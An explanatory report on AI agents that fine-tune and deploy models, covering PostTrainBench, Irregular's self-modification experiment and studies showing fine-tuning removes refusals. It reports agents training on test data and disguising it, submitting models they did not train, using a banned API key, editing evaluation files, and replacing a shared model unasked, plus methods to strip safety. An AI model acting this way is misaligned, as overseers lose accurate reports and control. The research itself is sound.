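# Overseeing AI agents that run fine-tuning jobs and modify model weights

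## What happens when an AI agent fine-tunes a model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, usually on a small amount of data and for a particular purpose. A company might download an open language model and train it for an hour or two on its own support conversations, so that it answers customers in the company's style. Until recently, a machine-learning engineer did this by hand. Coding agents, which are language models that can write programs, run them and act on the results, now do much of the work. They prepare data, start training jobs, adjust the settings and sometimes put the finished model into service. A training agent is an AI agent that can start such jobs or otherwise change a model.

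A training job can change more than the skill the user asked for. Safety behaviors that a developer has trained into a model, such as refusing to help build a weapon, are in the same network as its other abilities, and further training can alter both. Overseeing a training agent therefore involves limiting what it may start, recording what it did, testing the resulting model, and setting a rule for who may approve that model. The problem arises both at companies that adapt open models and at the labs that build the most capable ones.

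### The request and the data check

Hugging Face, which runs a large online repository of models and datasets called the Hub, documented one such job in detail in *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025). The job uses a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that lets Claude, Anthropic's language model, run training on rented machines. The user asks Claude in one sentence to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with about 0.6 billion weights, on a collection of programming-contest problems with solutions. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour.

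Claude first inspects the dataset with a short script that looks for the columns each training method needs and reports which methods the data fits. According to the instruction file for Hugging Face's *huggingface-llm-trainer* skill, this inspection costs about one cent, and badly formatted data causes more than half of all failed training runs. If the columns have the wrong names, Claude can write code to convert them. The inspection covers only format, so it doesn't catch examples that have the right columns but teach the model something its owner would not want.

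### The choice of method

For this request Claude picks supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The training program shows the model a question x and asks how probable it finds each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answer y. The average error over an answer of T tokens is the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and p is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The program then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

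θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The symbol ∇L(θ) is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Commonly used programs refine this rule, but the idea is the same. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data are hyperparameters, training settings that someone chooses before the run.

The skill also covers preference training, for when the user has pairs of answers and knows which answer in each pair is better. Direct preference optimisation, the version Hugging Face supports, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a baseline. It typically follows supervised fine-tuning.

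Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. In group relative policy optimisation, the variant in the skill, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores each one, for instance by checking a sum. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Whoever writes the scoring program decides what the model learns, and a coding agent can write it.

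The agent also decides how many of the weights to train. Training all of them takes a great deal of memory, so for larger models it uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Hugging Face's tutorial sets the threshold at 3 billion weights and its instruction file at 7 billion. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and for each matrix that LoRA adapts the update is

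W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is the original d × k matrix, and W' is the matrix that the model uses after training. Training changes only two matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), whose product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small whole number that the user or the agent picks in advance, and the constant α scales the update.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix W holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B contains 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A contains as many, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of the full matrix. An example script in an early version of the skill from Hugging Face sets r to 16 and α to 32, which doubles the product BA before adding it to W. The resulting add-on, or adapter, is a small file, only a few megabytes at rank 1 according to *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026). Adding BA can still change all 16.8 million entries in W.

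### Submission and monitoring

Claude then presents a plan that lists a graphics processor at about $0.75 an hour, about 20 minutes of training, a total cost of about $0.30, and the new model's name on the Hub. It ends the plan by asking, "Should I submit?" The user can change any item or ask for a trial run on 100 examples first. If the user says yes, the job runs on Hugging Face's machines, and the user can close the window.

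Hugging Face deletes everything on the machine when the job ends. The training script therefore has to upload the model before then, which requires an access token with permission to write to the user's account. The job receives this token at the start, before there is a model to inspect. During longer runs, the script also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, perhaps every 500 steps. If the job crashes, the user still has the last checkpoint uploaded to the Hub.

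While the job runs, a dashboard plots the loss, and the agent summarises the logs on request. In Hugging Face's sample exchange, the loss has dropped from 2.41 to 1.23 by step 850 of 1,200. By the formula above, the model's typical probability for the correct next token has risen from about 9% to about 29%. A falling loss means the model is getting better at imitating the training examples, but it doesn't measure behaviour that the examples leave out.

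### Evaluation and the safety measures

The Claude tutorial goes straight from monitoring to the finished model. A week later, Hugging Face's *Codex is Open Sourcing AI models* (2025) added an evaluation stage, this time using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for a fine-tuning experiment on the same contest problems, a written report, and a score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Codex starts the training job and queues a test of the unchanged model for comparison. The original Qwen3-0.6B solved 30.6% of the problems at the first attempt (another table in the same post has 30.4%), and the fine-tuned version solved 34.2%. The difference of about six problems could be due to chance.

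The same post suggests how many details an agent fills in itself. The plan in the sample report has a learning rate of 0.00005 and sets aside 5% of the data for evaluation. The job that Codex describes launching has a learning rate of 0.00002 and sets aside 2%. Hugging Face does not explain the difference, and the figures may belong to separate attempts, but someone who read only the plan would have the wrong settings for the model.

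HumanEval measures coding and nothing else. A test of safety behaviour, meaning the ways of responding that a developer has trained into a model to prevent harm, needs different questions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out:

attack success rate = harmful test requests carried out ÷ harmful test requests made

The measured rate depends on which requests the testers include and whether a person or another model judges the answers. Two rates are comparable only if the requests and the judge are the same.

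Testers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. The most informative test questions are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

A safety regression is a measurable loss of safety behaviour in a changed model compared with the model it came from. Suppose a model carries out 12 of 400 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 60 of the same 400 afterwards. Its attack success rate has risen from 3% to 15%, a regression of 12 percentage points, even though its coding score may have improved in the same run. If an agent retrains a model many times, the tester needs to compare every version with the same approved checkpoint, called the reference model. Otherwise, ten rises of one point each could go unnoticed because each looks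 harmless on its own.

### Upload, conversion and merging

When training ends, the script uploads the model to the Hub, where others can load it with two lines of code if the owner has made it public. If the user also wants a version that runs on a laptop, the agent starts another job, which adds the LoRA update to the original weights, as in the formula above, and then quantizes the result. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which by Hugging Face's figures shrinks a model of 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to between 2 and 8. Because quantization rounds the weights, the smaller model can behave somewhat differently from the one the agent tested.

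An agent with several fine-tuned versions of one model can also combine them without any further training. This is model merging, and its basic form is

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

θ₀ stands for the weights of the common starting model, θᵢ for those of the i-th fine-tuned version, and λᵢ for a number that sets how much of that version's change to include. With two versions and both λ at 0.5, the result is the plain average of the two. The arithmetic takes minutes and produces a model that nobody has trained or tested as such. It leaves no training log either, so an organisation that watches only for training jobs would miss it.

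### Which decisions the agent can now take

The tools have changed since those first posts. The December 2025 tutorial gave two upper limits for model size, 70 billion weights in one place and 7 billion in another. The later instruction file lists hardware for models above 13 billion and includes a script that ranks possible starting models by benchmark score. Anthropic offers the skills as a plug-in for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's page for the plug-in, *Hugging Face Skills*, shows 34,575 installs.

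Hugging Face also has an agent, ML Intern, whose work KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern* compares to that of a junior machine-learning engineer. Sharma and Abid (2026), in *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself*, report using it to build a smaller replacement for a 9-billion-weight model that rewrites prompts for an image generator. ML Intern asked for a budget, ran a small test, had the large model label 8,797 example requests, and trained a 0.8-billion-weight model on the results. The new model was ready the next day, cost $16 in computing, and returned valid output 99.7% of the time. Five more models followed within days, each public on the Hub with an evaluation.

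Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for other businesses, sells an agent that goes one stage further. As Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Agent Overview* describes it, the customer states a goal, approves a plan and a price, and gets back a model already in service. Between them these products cover nearly every choice that an engineer used to make:

| Stage | What a person used to decide | What an agent can now do |
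|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Which model to adapt | Recommend one after a look at the task and data (Fireworks AI) |
| Data | Which examples to use, and who labels them | Have a larger model label them (Sharma and Abid) |
| Method and hardware | Full training or LoRA, and on which machine | Choose both from the model's size (Hugging Face) |
| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, LoRA rank | Try about three combinations and propose the best (Fireworks AI) |
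| Evaluation | What counts as a good result | Write the scoring program (Fireworks AI) |
| Checkpoint | Which saved copy to keep | Pick the one with the best score (Hugging Face) |
| Release | Whether to publish the model or put it into service | Upload it (Hugging Face) or deploy it (Fireworks AI) |

A person can still step in, but the products differ in how firmly they guarantee it. In Hugging Face's tutorial, the agent asks "Should I submit?", but its instruction file requires it to write the script and submit the job immediately when a user asks for training. Nothing in the file requires the agent to wait for a yes. Fireworks AI's service itself holds the session until the customer answers.

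In Fireworks AI's process, the customer mainly approves a plan and its cost. The company lists two regular pauses for approval, one after planning and one after the trial of hyperparameters, and asks again only if a step would bring new spending. Both pauses come before full training, so in an ordinary run the customer gives the last approval before the finished model exists. Unless the customer chooses otherwise, the evaluation after training consists of the loss on held-out examples, and deployment comes next.

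## What do agents do when they are given training tools?

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents train models without needing approval for any step. The benchmark, first released in March 2026, gives a coding agent a small model, a powerful graphics processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. Nobody answers the agent's questions during that time.

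### The PostTrainBench task

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. PostTrainBench uses four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Agents have to train each model for each of seven tests, which makes 28 tasks. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on every task, or 84 runs per agent.

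The agent works on one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor and has unrestricted internet access. It receives no training data, starter code or hyperparameters. The instructions forbid it to train on the test's questions or answers, edit the evaluation script, fine-tune any model other than the assigned one, or ask the user for feedback. After the run, a second AI agent reads the code and decides whether the first one trained on test data or used a forbidden model. If so, the run receives the untrained model's score.

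The agent may run the evaluation script as often as it likes while it works. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of the shortcuts agents take in machine-learning tasks, points out that this script scores the model on the benchmark's actual test set. An agent can therefore train several versions and keep the one that does best on the same questions that decide its final score, without breaking any rules. Some of the improvement may be luck with those particular questions.

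### What the agents achieved

The best agent in March was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. The models it trained averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had reached 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, 17.1%. A later abstract of *PostTrainBench*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports 27.9% for the best agent. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so these scores are already out of date.

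The average is weighted. For each test i, the weight depends on how much the official version gained over the base model:

wᵢ = 1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

Rank and colleagues then divide each weight by the sum of all seven. Official training added 27.5 points on competition mathematics and 83.5 on function calling, so one point gained in mathematics counts about three times as much as one point gained in function calling.

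The March scores, averaged over the four models, were as follows (in %):

| Test | What the model has to do | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
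| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Medical conversations | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Base models often know an answer but write it in the wrong format. They scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would yield 25%. As the column with examples in the prompt shows, a few worked examples correct much of this without any training and bring the average to 18.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because Rank and colleagues used a different prompt format, but it suggests that on most of the tests, Opus 4.6 achieved little that a better prompt would not have.

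The exception is function calling, where the model must turn a plain request into a correctly written command for another program. With the weights above, the models that Opus 4.6 trained lead the prompted base models by 5.1 points overall. Function calling alone contributes about 5.5 points, so the trained models are slightly behind on the other six tests combined. Rank and colleagues expect that agents will get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think closing the remaining gap to the official models will be harder.

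Agents sometimes beat the developers' official versions of models on single tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model working in Codex, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, while the version Hugging Face had trained for tool use scored 84%. The margin was narrower on GPQA, where an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 33% and Google's version scored 31%.

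Google's engineers were building a model for general use, while the agent had to improve one score. A company that needs a model for a single job may well prefer the agent's version. But Rank and colleagues list safety among the purposes of official post-training, and none of the seven tests in PostTrainBench measures it. A model could score 89% on function calling and still carry out every harmful request it received. The medical test comes closest to measuring safety, but it mostly rewards thorough advice, because its 245 conversations were chosen to have criteria for completeness and no more than two negative criteria each.

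The agents in PostTrainBench also started from base models, which have little safety behaviour to lose. Companies more often give their agents a model that its developer has already trained to refuse certain requests. We therefore can't use PostTrainBench to estimate how often agents cause safety regressions, but it does show how they behave when they are rewarded for a score and can choose their own method.

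### How the agents worked

In one run described by Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write short Python programs. Claude first tested the base model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. Claude then searched the web for training data and wrote a filter to remove examples that contained function names from the test, using a list of more than 70 names.

The agent's first training job, with 203,178 examples, was far too large and was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of 150 test problems. With 48 minutes left, it started a last job that made two passes over up to 30,000 examples, and the resulting model scored 37.3%. The run took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model.

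The agent's engineering was competent, and it took care to keep test problems out of its training data. The time limit and the score explain nearly all its choices, including how many examples it used and how many passes it made over them.

The agents could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Preference training appeared once. The agents differed more in how many weights they changed. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA almost every time, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two thirds of its tasks.

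The agents spent most of their effort retrying the same method. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for one task, sometimes more, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. A single request can therefore leave behind several trained models, each with its own data and settings, while the user sees only the last or the best.

The software around a model also matters a lot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, which is hardly better than no training. A company that changes its agent software but keeps the same model may get quite different work from the agent.

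### How the agents broke the rules

The agents generally knew the rules, and several restated them in their notes. In one run, Claude noticed that the official version of Qwen3-1.7B was already good at function calling, reread its instructions, and concluded that it had to use the base model. In other runs, agents broke the rules in several ways.

The most common violation was training on test material. When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, the judge flagged this contamination 23 times across five agents. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was "to overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a script that prepared supposedly synthetic data, and in one case added "_custom" to the function names but left the problems unchanged. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot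 AI, read the medical test's grading criteria and wrote training examples to match them.

Some contamination could be accidental. Opus 4.6 trained on a public dataset that includes problems derived from HumanEval. The function-calling questions are labelled "train" on the Hugging Face Hub, although they are the evaluation data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did not identify them as such, and it broke the rule on that test with three of the four base models.

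The 89% result came from the same agent on the same test. A flagged run gets the untrained model's score, so the judge presumably cleared the run that produced this result. But Rank and colleagues say the judge may miss violations, so the 89% deserves somewhat less confidence.

Agents also submitted models they had not trained. After several failed attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 handed in the official version instead. It noted in its script that all its attempts had "produced garbage output". Claude had done something similar in an early trial, before Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions. In a company, a swap like this would leave customers using a different model from the one described in the records.

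A third kind of violation involved an API key, a password that lets a program use a paid online service. The agents had a key because some tests need OpenAI's models to grade answers, but they were explicitly banned from using it for anything else. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the ban ruled out generating training data with OpenAI's models, and switched to public datasets. Around the seventh hour, after several hours of garbled results, it considered using the key to generate a few hundred examples, then did so without mentioning the ban again.

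Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited text that a language model can take into account at once. In long sessions the software condenses earlier text to make room, and a restriction can be lost. If they are right, the agent didn't consider the rule and decide to break it. Their explanation would also mean that when an agent correctly restates a rule in the third hour, the key's owner has only weak evidence that it will still follow the rule in the seventh.

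Finally, agents interfered with the test. In an early trial, a Codex agent edited the evaluation software to raise its score. In a later one, Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3-3B with a prompt format that the evaluation script doesn't use for that model. The agent then changed the model's configuration file so that the script would treat SmolLM3-3B as a Qwen model and apply the format used in training. Gemini 3 Pro reported this in its final message to the user, so a reviewer could object.

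Violations varied widely between agents. Opus 4.6 had the top score and the most contamination flags, with 12 in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, and argue that stronger agents are better at finding ways around restrictions.

The evidence for that is thin, because the pattern comes largely from one agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second, with 21.6%, and had a clean record, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored 10.3% and 9.5% and broke the rules repeatedly. The comparison does support the more modest point that a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent followed its instructions.

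Many of these violations were easy to find because the agents had described them in comments and script notes. The attempt to rename functions suggests that violations won't always be this easy to find. It is also unclear how much other agents will help in finding the less obvious cases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench, a test for research agents, which carry out AI research over many steps. It found that these agents are not yet good enough at locating where in a piece of work the cheating occurred.

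### When the agent writes the test

In PostTrainBench, people chose the tests, but an agent like the one from Fireworks AI can write its own. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, studied how well an agent can design a test from scratch. Their agent, running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, proposed a set of ten tasks, watched two models attempt them, read criticism from an AI reviewer, and revised the set over ten rounds. The aim was to produce a valid but difficult test.

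Without human direction, the agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. When a researcher specified in detail what to measure and supplied the source material, Opus 5 scored 65.9% on the agent's test about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms and 84.4% on its test about avoiding research ideas that had already failed. A single sentence of direction helped much less, with scores of 83.1% and 90.7%.

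Only one run had no human direction, and it chose its own subject, so human advice does not fully explain the difference. Still, a test that nearly every model passes is useless for catching faults. The AI reviewer noted that in one draft, the evidence files given to the models contained the answers. In another, the bugs to be fixed were so well known that the models had probably memorised the solutions.

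### More structure, and newer models

PostTrainBench gives its agents a nearly empty workspace, which leaves a lot of room for both good ideas and cheating. Other systems leave less room. In autoresearch, an open-source project by Karpathy that *BAITBENCH* also describes, the agent trains a small language model from random weights and starts with ready-made scripts for data preparation and training.

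Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, restrict the agent further. Before any training, the agent draws up a menu of options under four headings: data sources, data processing, the mix of subjects, and training settings. A recipe consists of one option for each item on the menu. The agent proposes several recipes, and a statistical method uses earlier results to predict which is most worth trying. A fixed program, which the agent never writes, then loads the data, trains the model, tests it, and keeps evaluation data out of the training set.

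An agent can do better under these restrictions than without them. Liu and colleagues used six of the PostTrainBench tests and required a single model to do well on all of them. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, their method brought Qwen3-1.7B to an average of 41.1%, against 15.4% for the best competing system. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it brought Qwen3-4B to 53.8%, against 40.8%. These averages use a different formula from PostTrainBench's, so they are not comparable with the 23.2% above.

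Opus 4.6 broke the rules by looking up which function-calling questions its model had failed and generating training data aimed at those failures. One step of Liu and colleagues' method also generates data from a model's failures, but takes the failures from a separate dataset. Whether this technique counts as cheating depends on where the questions came from, and a reviewer who sees only the finished training examples may not be able to identify their source.

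Their method does nothing for safety by itself, however. It searches for the recipe r that gives the highest average over K subjects:

max s̄(M(r)), where s̄ = (s₁ + … + s_K)/K

M(r) is the model that the recipe produces, and s₁ to s_K are its scores in mathematics, coding and tool use, and science and health. A recipe that adds one point to the average and removes the model's refusals ranks above a recipe that does neither. To prevent this, the owner would have to add a safety score to the formula or set a minimum safety score that every recipe must meet.

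Newer agents may keep to their limits better than those in the March study. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), that model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its boundaries. Anthropic tested this in thousands of simulated scenarios, which now include long tasks and impossible ones. Impossible tasks are a useful addition because both the API key violation and Kimi K2.5's swap followed hours of failed training. Anthropic's test did not repeat PostTrainBench, so it gives no new figure to compare with the 12 flags in 84 runs.

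At the labs, people still direct most of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers, and reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Agents already complete fine-tuning jobs for the price of a meal, but replacing a researcher is much harder.

### Training that nobody asked for

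In all the cases so far, someone had asked the agent to train a model. Agent-initiated training is training that an agent starts without being told to train or replace a model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which this happened during ordinary software maintenance.

Irregular, a company that studies the security of AI systems, set up one open model in two roles. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent was supposed to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same checkpoint, as might happen at a company that hosts one capable model on its own machines and uses it for everything.

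The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up for the purpose. Asked to subtract 1.09 from the ratings in a table and store the result in a new column, it was supposed to return

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

No model could have learned kelp from the internet, and the application initially scored 0% on a set of held-out queries. Irregular could therefore attribute any later success to something the agent did.

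Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation and training tools, the model's weights, and a way to deploy a new model. It concluded that the shared model was causing the errors, fine-tuned it, and replaced the original with the fine-tuned version. It could have changed the software around the model instead, for instance by adding an explanation of kelp to the prompt.

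The application and the coding agent used the same checkpoint, so the replacement also became the model behind future copies of the agent. Irregular calls this self-modification, though the agent that did the training kept its old weights while it ran. The agent was repairing the application, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was trying to alter itself.

Irregular then varied the conditions and found that agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when the application offered a clear fix of its own. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or code repository suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the whole process, from preparing data to putting the new model into service. Failing partway isn't necessarily safe, because a half-finished update can leave a damaged model in place.

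Two further demonstrations concerned what such training does to the model. In one, the updated model learned sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. For example, an agent might collect real customer queries to use as training examples. If those queries contain names or account details, deleting the files afterwards does not remove that information from the weights, and an employee who was never allowed to open the files might get it by asking the model.

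In the other demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. Both changes reached every application and coding agent that used the shared model, so a team in the company with no connection to the faulty application would also have had a model that no longer refused certain requests. These demonstrations show that such damage is possible in a system like this one. They don't show how often it would happen in ordinary maintenance, which depends on the examples an agent chooses.

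### The agents had been given the tools

This is arguably unsurprising. Irregular gave the agent the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the result, then asked it to fix a model that knew nothing about kelp. Fine-tuning is a standard way to add missing knowledge to a model. An engineer with the same access and instruction might have done the same, and no rule forbade it.

Much of this is correct. The agent did not break into anything or get around a restriction. The invented language also made retraining unusually attractive, because the model failed on every query. When a real application gets one answer in twenty wrong, the fault may well lie in the surrounding code. Irregular's results suggest that agents retrain less when they can see a fix in that code. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents will retrain models in practice.

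But the access that Irregular provided is not unusual, since agents that use the tools from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI already upload or deploy the models they train. A company that hosts an open model has the weights on its own machines, where a coding agent with broad permissions may be able to reach them. The company could then end up with Irregular's arrangement without anyone deciding that the agent should be able to replace the model.

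The comparison with an engineer is also incomplete, because an engineer who wanted to replace a model that several teams depend on would normally tell them first, and would expect trouble if they didn't. The agent had only its instruction, which specified a result but not how to achieve it. Irregular argues that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate, but together can cause a lasting change that nobody separately approved. This seems right to us only when the owner has not already decided whether to make the change, and in the experiment the owner had not.

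A company could respond by adding an instruction that forbids retraining. That would probably prevent many cases, since agents in PostTrainBench followed their rules in most runs. But the best reason not to rely on an instruction alone comes from the same study, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a written ban, restated it correctly, and used the key four and a half hours later. A key that worked only for grading would have stopped it whether or not the ban was still in its context. The objection is therefore most persuasive as an argument about permissions. If the agent retrained the shared model because it could, removing its access to the weights or the deployment path would have prevented the replacement, however strongly the task suggested training.

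## Does fine-tuning on harmless data make a model less safe?

It often does, but the measured loss ranges from almost nothing to most of a model's refusals. Irregular's agent removed a refusal while repairing an application, and since 2023 researchers have found similar losses after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of their studies concern benign fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning on harmless data with no intention of weakening safety.

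### The 2023 result

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They made a single pass over the data and, for Llama, used the officially recommended settings.

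The safety test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answer scored 5, so it is a strict version of the attack success rate.

After training on Alpaca, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. After training on Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Llama's rate also rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. Each request came with the same instructions before and after training, so the instructions can't explain the difference.

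The drop in safety was consistently among the largest for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a test without these subjects would have found a smaller drop.

Deliberate attacks raised the harmfulness rate much more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But an attacker knows what they have done to the model, while a company that trains on its own harmless data has no particular reason to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

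### Some harmless examples do far more damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether particular examples caused the damage. They removed entries with harmful keywords from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the rest by their similarity to a few known harmful examples. They measured similarity using either the model's internal activity or the change each example would make to the weights, so two texts on unrelated subjects could count as similar.

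They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful requests, none of which the original model had fulfilled. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 13.0%. After training on 100 of the selected ones, it was 71.0%, compared with 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. For Dolly, the rate was 8.2% with random examples and 53.3% with selected ones. With the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, it was 3.8%.

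These are averages of five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points for random Alpaca examples and 17.4 for the selected Dolly ones. A single run could easily turn out much better or worse than the average.

Many of the most damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems. He et al. also found that random maths problems did more damage than random general instructions. This is a problem for anyone who screens training data by reading it, because a maths problem contains nothing visibly harmful.

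### Compliance with harmful requests in newer models

Studies of newer models measure three outcomes: whether a model complies with more harmful requests, whether it takes unsafe actions when working as an agent, and whether it behaves badly on subjects unrelated to its training. Compliance, which Qi and He measured, has the most evidence.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with different training methods, making five passes over either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They tested the models on requests from Qi's benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Training all of Llama's weights on 100 examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. Using LoRA on the same 100 examples lowered the rate from 6.2% to 2.4%, but using it on 5,000 examples raised the rate to 44.8%.

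The full training in this study was harsh enough to cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would yield about 25%. A company would probably notice such a drop and discard the model. Qwen's result is more worrying because its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% after 100 examples, while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

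Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 further examples of refusals, which brought the success rate of attacks on it to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 59.6%.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much less damage from ordinary data. They used LoRA to train two Llama models and Qwen3-4B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B's average harmfulness score rose from 1.01 to 1.13 on the five-point scale Qi used. The other two models also stayed near 1. After training on 1,000 school maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B still refused about 97% of the requests, so maths data isn't always damaging.

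They then built harmless examples designed to weaken safety. Each paired a harmless request that the original model tended to refuse with an ordinary helpful answer. A content filter flagged none of them. Training on them raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.82 and the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 1% to 94%. The model refused ordinary harmless requests about as often as before, so its users might not have noticed the change.

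A company could do something similar by accident. For example, a hospital or security firm may want to train a model to stop refusing legitimate questions that sound dangerous. This would probably do less damage than the designed data, though. When Wang and colleagues simply had a model reword instructions in an overcautious style, 23% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 94% for the designed examples.

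*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that process sound also become less safe after training on harmless audio. The effect depends on the design of the encoder, which turns sound into something the language model can process.

### Unsafe actions by agents

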